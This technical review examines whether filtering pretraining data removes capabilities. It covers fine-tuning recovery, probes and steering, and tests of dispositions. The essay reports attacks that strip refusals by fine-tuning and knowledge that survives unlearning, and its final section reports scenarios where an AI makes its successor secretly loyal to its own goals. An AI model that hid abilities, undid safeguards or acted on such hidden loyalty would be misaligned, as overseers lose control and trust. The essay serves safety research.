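Fine-tuning restored more than the model's test score. After the researchers trained the recovered model and the twin further on the same laboratory measurements, their correlations for viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other. The recovered model lagged on a few individual tests, by 0.136 at worst, but it was close to a full replacement for the twin.

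The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that filtering is effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning." That fairly describes how much effort recovery takes, but it leaves open whether the filtered models had to learn about viruses from scratch. Comparing them with their unfiltered twins does show how much the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues note that other researchers improved Evo 2, a filtered model of genomes, by fine-tuning it on viral genomes, but nobody knows how well it would have done without the filter.

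The compute needed for recovery was also a poor guide to the size of the loss. In the model with 650 million weights, removing all viral proteins did 82 percent of its damage to human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, and 6.5 percent to phages and unclassified viruses. Yet fine-tuning the version with the widest filter restored the human-infecting group by the first check, at no more than 0.6 exaFLOPs, while phages and unclassified viruses took 4.1 to 4.6. This is probably because retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, dominate the human-infecting group. The unfiltered models predict retroviruses better than any other viral family, so retroviruses are presumably easy to learn from few examples. Fine-tuning can restore an entirely missing subject with little compute if the subject is simple enough.

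Larger models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had left them so much further behind that they needed a larger share of pretraining tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with size in language models.

### The family left out of fine-tuning

Retroviruses made up only 3 percent of the removed viral proteins but accounted for about 78 percent of the damage to the largest model's predictions of viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues therefore repeated the fine-tuning without retroviruses to see whether this one family had distorted their estimates. They found that it had not, because predictions for the other viruses recovered with about the same amount of fine-tuning at every model size up to 3 billion weights.

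This experiment resembles Deeb and Roger's test, but its main test of recovery covered only viral families in the fine-tuning data, which excluded retroviruses. To learn whether fine-tuning uncovers a behavior or teaches it, one would train on the other families and test on retroviruses. If predictions for retroviruses also recovered, either the model already contained some information about them, or viral proteins share enough structure that training on some families improves predictions for others. The second explanation is less likely, because most of the damage from the narrow filters was within the families they removed.

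### What training without viruses restored

The fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins at least partly separates uncovering a behavior from teaching it. Maiwald and colleagues excluded any protein that resembled a test protein from the training data. In the largest model with the widest filter, the correlation for viral proteins still rose from 0.141 to 0.214.

The measurements contained nothing about viruses, so they can't have replaced the missing viral sequences. The model must have been able to learn part of what it needs to predict viral mutations without those sequences. This makes sense because viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins, and a model trained on tens of millions of non-viral sequences has learned a good deal of that chemistry. The ability was partly present, and the filter could not have removed that part without also removing the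 non-viral data.

How large that part was depends on the comparison with the unfiltered twin, which received the same training:

| Correlation for viral proteins | Before | After non-viral training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.141 | 0.214 | +0.073 |
| Unfiltered twin | 0.257 | 0.305 | +0.048 |
| Gap | 0.116 | 0.091 | −0.025 |

Fine-tuning closed 63 percent of the gap between the filtered model and its twin's starting point. But the twin also improved, by about two-thirds as much, so most of the training's effect was to make both models better at predicting mutations in general. The gap between the two models narrowed by 22 percent. On a second collection of viral measurements, with no relatives in the training data, it narrowed by 20 percent, from 0.154 to 0.123. About a fifth is therefore a better estimate of what the filtered model regained relative to its twin. This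 estimate is rough because the changes are small, they were measured on 18 and 16 sets of viral data, and the researchers pretrained only one model of each kind.

### When recovery costs more than the filter explains

The DETER experiment, which Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026, gives good reason to doubt that a model has a lot to learn just because it needs a lot of training to recover. The models that recovered most slowly had also taken reverse steps, which made them worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, each model needed to match the loss of its unfiltered twin. Each document filter had removed 20 percent of the tokens.

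| Weights | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then unlearning | Document filter with reverse steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The models in the second and last columns had the same documents missing from their ordinary training, yet the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the behavior differed by a factor of 3 at the smallest size and 20 at the largest. This amount can therefore be far higher than the missing text alone would make it, so it doesn't measure whether the behavior is absent.

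The model with reverse steps may have had less medical knowledge, which could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. The document filter leaves passing mentions of medicine in the text, and the reverse steps may have erased what the model learned from them. Before fine-tuning, this model did assign lower probabilities to correct medical answers than the model with document filtering alone. But the token filter also removes passing mentions, and the largest token-filtered model needed only 0.23 million tokens, a ninth as many.

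The other possibility is that the reverse steps left the weights in an arrangement from which medicine is hard to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave the choice between these explanations to future work. Their comparison of two training setups does show that a model can have a higher loss on medical text and still be easier to restore by fine-tuning. An optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages of its past adjustments. When ordinary and reverse steps shared these averages, a model with 224 million weights had a PubMed loss 25.23 above its twin's. With separate averages, the gap was 8.11. Yet the model with shared averages took less fine-tuning to restore, 2.5 times as much as a document-filtered model, compared with 3.4 times for the model with separate averages. Nearly all of the extra loss in the shared-average model disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

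Deeb and Roger anticipated the problem in 2024. They objected to relearning time as a test of unlearning because nobody knows how long a model without the knowledge should take to learn it, and because developers can use methods that deliberately slow fine-tuning. They tried their own test on one such method, which adds noise to a model's internal activity on harmful text. After a more thorough search for good training settings, they recovered as much knowledge as they did from the original model. It would be worth running the same test on Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model, by training it on some medical facts and checking whether others return. If they did, the reverse steps had hidden knowledge that got past the filter.

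DETER also weakens a more appealing sign of absence, the gradual recovery that Rathi and Radford saw in their filtered models. With reverse steps, the loss fell even more gradually than with filtering alone. A sudden recovery is still good evidence of suppression, but a slow one is consistent with ignorance, resistance or both.

### Why 100,000 tokens were enough in one experiment and 305 million were not in another

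The most likely reason that fine-tuning undid Glarou and Jaggi's document filter so much sooner than the filters of O'Brien and colleagues is the difference between measuring loss and measuring exam scores. Neither experiment tested this, but Glarou and Jaggi have some evidence for it. They kept fine-tuning models of their two largest sizes well after these matched their twins' loss on PubMed, up to about 16 million tokens for the largest. At the end, the models with reverse steps still did worse on medical questions than the models with document filtering alone. So two models can both match the twin's loss on medical papers but differ in how well they answer medical questions.

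The remaining explanations are hypotheses. One is that the attacked models had an unfair advantage in style because they had trained on PubMed papers, while the twin had trained on web pages. Fine-tuning the twin on the same PubMed tokens would show how much of the gain came from style, as it did for the protein models.

Another possible explanation is that a smaller twin is easier to match. Glarou and Jaggi's largest models had 1 billion weights and trained on about 20 billion tokens, so even the twin can't have learned much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues' models were nearly seven times as large and trained on 550 billion tokens. But undoing the document filter took slightly less fine-tuning as Glarou and Jaggi's models grew, falling from 130,000 tokens to 100,000. It took more in larger protein models, so the effect of size may depend on the subject or the measure.

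The 305-million-token attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models may also have been too short, since it used 0.06 percent as many tokens as their pretraining. The largest protein model needed 0.25 to 0.4 percent in the case that took the most fine-tuning, and the same share for O'Brien and colleagues' models would be about 1.4 to 2.3 billion tokens. Different kinds of model may not need the same proportion, however, and a short attack would explain only why the exam score lagged. It makes the 100,000-token figure, which is 0.0005 percent, more puzzling.

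Researchers could fairly easily test whether the choice of measure explains the disagreement by repeating O'Brien and colleagues' attack and recording both the loss on unseen papers and the exam score at every checkpoint. If the filtered models matched the twin's loss early but its exam score late or never, the two experiments would agree. If both scores lagged, the explanation would have to lie in the models, the filters or the training method.

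## What probes and steering show about a filtered model

Fine-tuning a model to uncover a behavior may teach it that behavior, but probing doesn't change the model. Researchers have found traces of a removed subject in a filtered model's activations using probes, but they disagree about whether such traces mean the model has the behavior.

### What a linear probe measures

Let $h_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for a piece of text. Barez and colleagues write a linear probe as

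$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b).$$

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight in $W$, sums the results and adds a constant $b$. The function $g$ turns the sum into a prediction $\hat{y}$, such as the probability that the text is an insult. To build an insult detector, an evaluator collects a few thousand messages, labels each as insulting or harmless, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. The evaluator then checks the probe on new messages.

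If the probe does well, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property. The model may still not use it, since the information could be left over from earlier processing. A probe that does badly is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

A probe for insults in a filtered model may be able to tell insulting messages from others by vocabulary alone. The insulting messages already contain the insults, and those words affect the activations whether or not the model ever learned what they mean. Even a model that does recognize abuse may be unable to write it.

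### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe also learns from its labels, and it may learn so much from them that its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

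A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe is less informative because it could memorize nearly any set of labels, and the scores on the real labels alone would not have shown this.

Even the linear probe memorized a lot, because it was trained on almost 40,000 labeled sentences. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences made the word-labeling probes more selective, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. On the harder task of finding which word in a sentence depends on which, using fewer examples also lowered accuracy on the real labels.

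*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as little more than lookup tables, because a word in a control task always has the same label, whereas in real language "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which is to count how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the help of the activations. A probe that needs a lot of training to reach high accuracy then scores worse than one that gets there quickly.

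Neither remedy helps when the probe uses information that was already in the input. To check for that, the evaluator can train the same probe on a network that never learned the subject. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports such a test on BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was favorable much better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the probes on the real model did not do significantly better at any layer, apparently because the words in the review were enough to make the prediction.

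A network with random weights is a weak baseline. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, say that the ideal baseline is a model trained from scratch without the concept, but that this is too expensive, so they used invented authors, whom no model can have read about. In ten models, they recorded the activations for questions about Harry Potter and about the invented authors, then subtracted the activations for the same questions with the names removed. The differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter and in scattered directions for the invented authors. They interpret the first pattern as a mark of knowledge and the second as a mark of ignorance.

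The comparison is weak because questions about one series of novels are more alike than questions about various authors, so the activations might scatter more for the authors even in a model that knew them well. A filtered model could fix this. The evaluator can ask it and its unfiltered twin the same questions, so that only the training data differ, though the filtered model may still know some of the filtered material.

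### Probes for answers a model doesn't give

A probe for knowledge can look for recognition of the right answer instead of a property of the question. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrowed the idea from a police test that presents a suspect with a true detail of the crime among false ones. The model gets a question $q$ with $k$ options, and $x_{q,j}$ is its activation at the end of option $j$. On a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly, with $c$ as the correct option, Dingeto computed the average difference between right and wrong options:

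$$w=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\Big(x_{q,c}-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq c}x_{q,j}\Big).$$

For a new question, the probe takes the option whose activation lies furthest along $w$ to be the one the model recognizes. When Dingeto told eight models to answer wrongly, the probe still picked the right option 70 to 87 percent of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it was right 28 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It also worked on a password-locked model and a circuit-broken one.

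After unlearning, the probe's accuracy fell to the level of questions the model had never known. This suggests that the knowledge is absent but doesn't prove it, because Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge from unlearned models by fine-tuning them on other facts. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes a stronger probe, which starts as a copy of the model's output layer and learns to write out the missing answers from the activations of an earlier layer. The paper tests these probes on answers held out from training and concludes that unlearning mostly leaves the information in the activations.

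The disagreement is partly about the strength of the probe. A copy of the output layer has millions of adjustable weights and can learn a lot from its training answers, so testing it on held-out answers is fair only if the training answers don't help predict them. But a simple probe can miss things. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports a tiny network in which training on other outputs was enough to weaken one output, though stronger probes could still recover some of the information behind it.

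Simple probes may also miss more in larger models. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes a linear probe that predicts whether a model knows the answer to a question before the model writes anything. Given a random pair of questions, one known and one unknown, the probe scores the known one higher 95 percent of the time in a model with 8 billion weights, 92 percent in one with 12 billion and 89 percent in one with 31 billion. With shuffled labels, the figure is about 50 percent, as expected by chance. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a failed probe might be weaker evidence that a behavior is absent in a large model than in a small one.

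### Traces of viruses in a model trained without them

The best-known probing result on a filtered model comes from *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), which tested a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. Evo 2 predicts genetic sequences much as a language model predicts text, and its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, such as humans) out of its training data. The tests, called BioRiskEval, include laboratory measurements of more than 150,000 mutations in viruses that infect humans.

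Wei and colleagues ranked the mutations by the probability Evo 2 assigned to each mutated sequence. The ranking was close to useless, with a rank correlation of 0.034 with the laboratory measurements. A linear probe on the same network reached 0.159. Fine-tuning the model on viral genomes for 2,000 steps, which took 29 hours on one high-end chip, raised the probability ranking's correlation to 0.164. They also trained the probe on Llama 3.1, a language model of similar size that had not trained on genetic sequences, and the Evo 2 probe scored 52.8 percent higher.

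| Method | Labeled mutations for training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's output | None | 0.034 |
| Evo 2's output after fine-tuning | None | 0.164 |
| Probe on Evo 2 | 5,600 | 0.159 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 | 5,600 | about 0.104 |

The table gives output scores for 16 sets of measurements and probe scores for 14 of them. The Llama figure follows from the 52.8 percent margin.

They also trained a probe on Evo 2 to predict how deadly influenza strains are in mice. The probe learned from only 37 strains, and in the best layer its predictions for the other 332 had a correlation of 0.46 with the measured values. That was 77 percent better than Llama's correlation, which implies about 0.26 for Llama. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that each probe accounts for, about 21 percent for Evo 2 and 7 percent for Llama.

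Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired the harmful knowledge in pretraining despite the filter. They point out that fine-tuning barely improved the probes, as one would expect if the knowledge was already there and fine-tuning only taught the model to express it. They also say the correlations are modest and don't show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat.

### Latent knowledge or general features with labels

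Alternatively, as with the protein models, Evo 2 could have learned general features, such as which changes tend to disrupt a protein, from the sequences the filter left in. The probe would then have learned from the labels how those features relate to success in particular viruses.

The probe's performance could have come from its labels. It trained on 400 labeled mutations from each of the 14 collections and predicted other mutations from the same collections, while the score of 0.034 used no labels. The comparison with unfiltered models has the same flaw. The probe did about as well as ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not removed these viruses, but Wei and colleagues scored ESM 2 from its output, without labels. A probe on ESM 2 might well have done better.

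The Llama result also supports this explanation. The same 5,600 labels got Llama, a language model with no training on genetic sequences, about two-thirds of the way to Evo 2's score. So the small size of the label set, about 11 kilobytes if each label takes 2 bytes, doesn't establish that the ability was mostly in Evo 2 already. Evo 2's advantage over Llama shows that training on genomes helped, but not that the helpful part was about viruses.

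Fine-tuning barely improved the probe, which fits both explanations. Evo 2 may already have had the knowledge, or fine-tuning may have taught it new things about viruses that improved its output nearly fivefold but that the probe didn't depend on. Training the probe only on non-viral mutations would help to decide, because then the labels couldn't supply anything specific to viruses. Maiwald and colleagues took this precaution with the probe in their protein experiment.

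Other results from Wei and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 really was missing something. They fine-tuned it on groups of related viruses, leaving some out, and measured how well it predicted the sequences of the viruses they had left out. When they left out one species but trained on others in its genus, Evo 2 soon predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its pretraining. When they left out a whole genus, the results were much weaker. In one family of viruses, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 20 percent after 1,000 steps but stayed above the level for harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

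Training Evo 2 on some genera of viruses improved it mainly on close relatives of those viruses, which looks like learning. If it had intact knowledge of viruses that it didn't express, the training should have brought out the other genera too, just as training password-locked models on part of a locked subject usually unlocked the rest. For mutation effects, general features with labels therefore seem a better explanation than suppressed knowledge.

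The influenza result is harder to attribute to the probe's own training, because a probe can't learn much from 37 labels. But many influenza strains are closely related, and a random split probably puts related strains in both the training and test sets. The probe could then do fairly well by identifying a strain's group and predicting that it's as deadly as its relatives. Holding out whole groups of strains would test this.

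The probes can still be harmful. Someone who has the labels can use them to train a probe on Evo 2's general features and get better predictions than the filtered model's output provides. The result shows a weakness of the filter as a safeguard, even if it doesn't show that the filter failed to keep out what the model would have learned from the removed genomes.

### How steering tests for a behavior

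A probe can find a trace that the model never uses. Steering tests whether changing the trace changes what the model does. To look for suppressed insults, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Get a vector $v$ from insulting and harmless messages, either by subtracting their average activations or by taking the weights of a linear probe.
2. Give the model ordinary requests and add $\alpha v$ to its activations as it answers.
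3. Raise the strength $\alpha$ in steps, and grade the answers for both abuse and fluency.

At low strengths, steering may have little effect, and at very high ones the model usually produces gibberish. The test succeeds if the model writes fluent insults that suit the conversation at strengths in between. The vector is the same for every request, so it can't contain a remark about one user's cooking and another's driving. The model has to compose those itself, so success is good evidence that insults were suppressed. It doesn't show how the model produces insults. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can affect several features at once or produce the behavior by a route the model wouldn't normally use.

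A failure to steer the model is much harder to interpret. Dingeto checked the recognition probe by adding its direction to the activations for a wrong option on questions the model could answer. The model then chose that option 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for 150 random vectors, which is clear evidence that the direction has an effect. But steering with it still failed about four times in five, even though the model had learned the subject.

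### Why a filtered model may be harder to steer

Filtering might make steering less reliable even when some of the behavior remains. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. 4chan's share of the training text ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points.

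They began with a toy network that had to represent 12 features with only four numbers per layer, so the features had to share. If $v_i$ is the direction, of length 1, that stands for feature $i$, they define how entangled the feature is with the others as

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

A value near 1 means that another feature lies along almost the same line, so changing one also changes the other. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, but they became less so as Li and colleagues added examples of them.

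The researchers didn't measure entanglement in Olmo, but they did train a linear probe on each of the network's 384 attention heads (small components that pass information between words) to recognize toxic statements. Average accuracy was only 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25 percent forum text than in the one trained with none. The difference was clearer among the most accurate heads, which are the ones that matter for steering. Of the 50 words and word fragments closest to the best probe's direction, about 11 were toxic in the model trained on forum text and 6 in the clean one, so the clean model also had some concept of toxicity.

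They then steered the models away from toxicity at three strengths. An automated rater scored the models' continuations of two prompt sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, from 0 to 100. The last column is the model's loss on ordinary text, which rises as steering does more damage.

| Forum text | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
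| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Weak steering lowered the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the model with 10 percent forum text but by only 5 points in the clean model. Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the advantage, because the same strength can damage them by different amounts. Medium steering of the forum-text model raised the loss to about the same level as strong steering of the clean one. At that level, the forum-text model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8 against 20) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14 against 13). Steered toxicity rose again when the share of forum text went above 10 percent.

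Steering may fail to produce a behavior that a filtered model still has, because the steering direction doesn't isolate that behavior well. If a model saw few insults in training, its direction for them may overlap with directions for anger, slang or quoted speech. Steering along that direction would then affect all of these, and might degrade the model's English before any insults appeared.

This is an inference from the study, not a finding, because Li and colleagues steered only away from toxicity. A model can become less toxic by recognizing and avoiding hostile language, but it has to produce hostile language to become more toxic. Steering toward toxicity could therefore fail because the direction is poor or because the model lacks the ability to produce such language, and the evaluator needs controls to tell which.

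### Controls for a steering test

The simplest control is to steer with random vectors of the same length as $v$. Any large disturbance can make a model behave oddly, and a grader may mistake some of the odd outputs for abuse. If random vectors produce as many insults as $v$ does, the effect doesn't depend on the direction of $v$.

When steering fails to make the filtered model abusive, the evaluator can test the method on the unfiltered twin by computing a vector in the twin from the same messages and checking whether it makes the twin abusive. If it doesn't, the method is too weak to support a conclusion about the filtered model. If it does, the evaluator can try the twin's vector in the filtered model. Fluent insults would then suggest that the filtered model could already write them and that its own vector was poor at eliciting them.

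Two networks trained on different data may represent the same concept along different directions, so the evaluator would first have to fit a translation between their activations on harmless text and check it with a harmless behavior, such as writing formally. If the translated formality vector makes the filtered model write formally but the translated insult vector has no effect, absence becomes a more likely explanation.

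Some evaluators may prefer to search for a better vector by optimizing it until the model produces a chosen output. This is more powerful, but the vector itself can then contain the answer. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placed one trainable vector at the start of a model's input and optimized it until the model reproduced a given text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly this way. The method worked equally well for fan fiction published after the model's release, which the model can't have memorized, and it also worked for 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

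*Progressive Cramming* (2026) reports that putting the same text in lowercase greatly changes the path the optimization takes, so these vectors seem to depend more on the exact tokens than on the meaning. A vector optimized to make a filtered model write a particular insult could therefore contain that insult. Kuratov and colleagues changed the model's input, and a vector added at a middle layer may hold less. The precaution, as with fine-tuning, is still to optimize the vector on some examples and test it on unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they attacked the activations of their filtered models, though a vector that passes may still have taught the model a general test-taking trick. A vector computed by averaging many messages is safer because it isn't optimized to produce a particular answer.

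### Work on the released Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues published the weights of both their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can run these tests on them. So far, follow-up work has mostly examined fine-tuning. *Bergson* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the strictly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly about the removed subject, and estimated how much each token had contributed to its score on the weapons-related biology exam. They then repeated the training without the most influential 10 percent of tokens. The loss on the exam rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they dropped a random 10 percent. The recovery evidently depended on particular passages. This fits the idea that fine-tuning supplied missing content, but passages that taught the model how to handle exam questions could have had the same effect.

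Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, address what an evaluator could conclude from a perfect probe that found nothing. Let $Z$ be the activations under examination and $Y$ the correct answers. If

$$I(Y;Z)=0,$$

then no probe of any kind can do better on $Z$ than by guessing from how common each answer is. They prove that a model can meet this condition and still recover the behavior after a single step of fine-tuning. In their example, a final layer ignores its input, but the layers below it still compute everything needed. A probe on those lower layers could find the information, so an evaluator who wants to argue for absence has to examine the whole network and not just the layer where the behavior usually appears.

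Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned the released models on exam questions. Rescaling some of the filtered model's weights, without changing its answers, let it fit the training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. They conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported was just an artifact of weight scaling. Their results on new questions are less decisive. Rescaling reduced the filtered model's deficit from 15 points to 6, leaving it at 54 percent against 60. With three runs of each model and a spread of up to 5 points between runs, the remaining gap could be due to chance or to knowledge that the filter kept out.

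Dingeto's recognition probe would suit these models. An evaluator could compute the direction from ordinary questions that both models answer correctly, then apply it to the biology exam, so the test would need no labels from the target domain. If the filtered model recognized the right answers as often as its twin, the filter would have hidden the knowledge rather than kept it out. If recognition fell to the level of unknown questions in the filtered model but not in the twin, that would support absence. However, unlearned models give the same result, and fine-tuning can still restore their knowledge.

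## Whether findings about knowledge hold for dispositions

The best evidence that filtering keeps something out of a model comes from exams in biology and medicine. Developers would also like to keep out tendencies such as abusing users, deceiving them or helping with harmful requests, but a tendency may not depend on particular documents the way a fact does. O'Brien and colleagues raised this problem. Their biology filter had held up well, but two other groups that filtered out toxic and harmful text found that their models were sometimes less resistant to attacks than unfiltered ones.

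### Why dispositions might be harder to filter out

Both groups suspected that a model has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that this can't be true in general, since their own models became safer by never learning the subject. They suggest that it applies only to dispositions, which "do not require precise knowledge to be exhibited." Facts, by contrast, come from a small share of documents that a filter can remove. They present this as a hypothesis, and the easiest way to assess it is by how much information an attacker has to supply.

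A model has to get a missing fact from outside, but a disposition may require only a choice between replies the model can already produce, such as a hostile one and a friendly one. Specifying that choice takes about one bit of information. A filter might make the hostile reply very rare in ordinary use, yet a short prompt or a little fine-tuning would still bring it out. If the hypothesis is right, filtering can lower the default rate of a disposition but will usually leave it suppressed rather than absent.

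### Models trained without harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They then trained every model to refuse harmful requests, after which almost all such requests failed. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

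| Pretraining text | Compliance after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus moderately harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models 5 points more compliant. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The filter also removed a good deal of ordinary knowledge, and that loss could have affected the result too.

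Compliance is an unusual disposition, because developers deliberately teach models to do what users ask. When mathematics training weakens the refusals, ordinary helpfulness remains, and no filter for harmful text would remove it. The experiment therefore measures how long refusal training lasts after different kinds of pretraining, but provides little evidence about whether the filtered model had learned any inclination to do harm.

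O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of these models, one filtered and one not, by fine-tuning each for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then tested each on 250 other requests. The filtered models were only slightly more resistant on average, and they were much more vulnerable than the unfiltered ones when the prompt contained examples of compliance. Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly against fine-tuning on biology papers, worked well here.

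The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret because the training examples demonstrated compliance, which is easy to teach. The prompting result is more informative because the examples answered other requests, so the model had to supply the content of each new answer, and because the grader also scored correctness. O'Brien and colleagues warn that models this small may not be representative.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released with all their safety measures. It refused nearly all direct harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, it complied with more than 75 percent of them, as did an ordinary model with refusal training. Even with a procedure for steering its output away from harmful text, SafeLM complied with more than 60 percent. Moral lessons in pretraining had helped refusals survive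 mathematics training, but they did little to protect refusals from training meant to remove them.

### Harmful answers from permitted text

Li and colleagues also built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, so that they knew everything their models had read. Some texts started with a drug and gave its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), while others started with an effect and named a drug that causes it. They counted only the second kind as harmful, and only when the effect was dangerous, because the first kind is useful as a warning about side effects. They removed all the harmful text and trained a model with 135 million weights on the rest.

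After refusal training, this model still gave the harmful answer 30.6 percent of the time when the attacker wrote the start of its reply, and 43.2 percent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. The filter had removed one way of stating the fact but left text saying that drug B causes heart failure, and the model had learned from harmless examples how to name a drug from its effect.

When Li and colleagues also removed the warnings about dangerous side effects, both rates fell almost to zero, as O'Brien and colleagues would predict for knowledge. Accuracy on harmless questions also fell, from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. We can't conclude that the stricter filter made the model less willing to help with harm, because a willing model that doesn't know the answer also fails this test. To measure willingness separately, an evaluator needs harmful requests that any fluent model could carry out, such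 as writing a message to humiliate a classmate.

Their own remedy kept the side effects and inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe," after every passage of the training text. This cut the two rates to 7.6 and 2.2 percent without lowering accuracy. In a larger model trained on real web text, however, the protection depended on the developer controlling later fine-tuning and the format of prompts. Without that control, fine-tuning on harmful answers raised compliance from 7 to 79.5 percent, so the verdicts had mostly suppressed behavior the model was still capable of.

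Image generators can also produce the kinds of images that were filtered out of their training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained only on images a classifier had rated safe still produced unsafe images about 15 to 17 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on attractive, safe images raised the rate in every model. The paper suggests that this fine-tuning simply made the models more capable and their images more realistic, so a higher default rate need not mean that fine-tuning released a hidden tendency.

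### Removing text about misbehaving AI

Some researchers worry that a model trained to act as an AI assistant will behave like the AI systems described in its training text. If so, stories about murderous computers, and even research papers about deceptive models, could help produce the behavior they describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by removing most discussion of AI from the training text of a model with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter removed any document that named an AI company or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "manipulates." This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents, and the team repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

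They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. The table shows how often four models chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what developers want, on the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts. Two of the models had trained on unfiltered text plus millions of artificial documents about AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of their training data.

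| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training | After, when told "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AI | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |

Filtering lowered the default rate by 14 points before post-training, and part of that effect lasted. After post-training, the difference was 4 to 10 points, depending on the opening instructions. On 1,503 other scenarios, based on a textbook, the difference was 18 points before post-training and 5 to 13 after.

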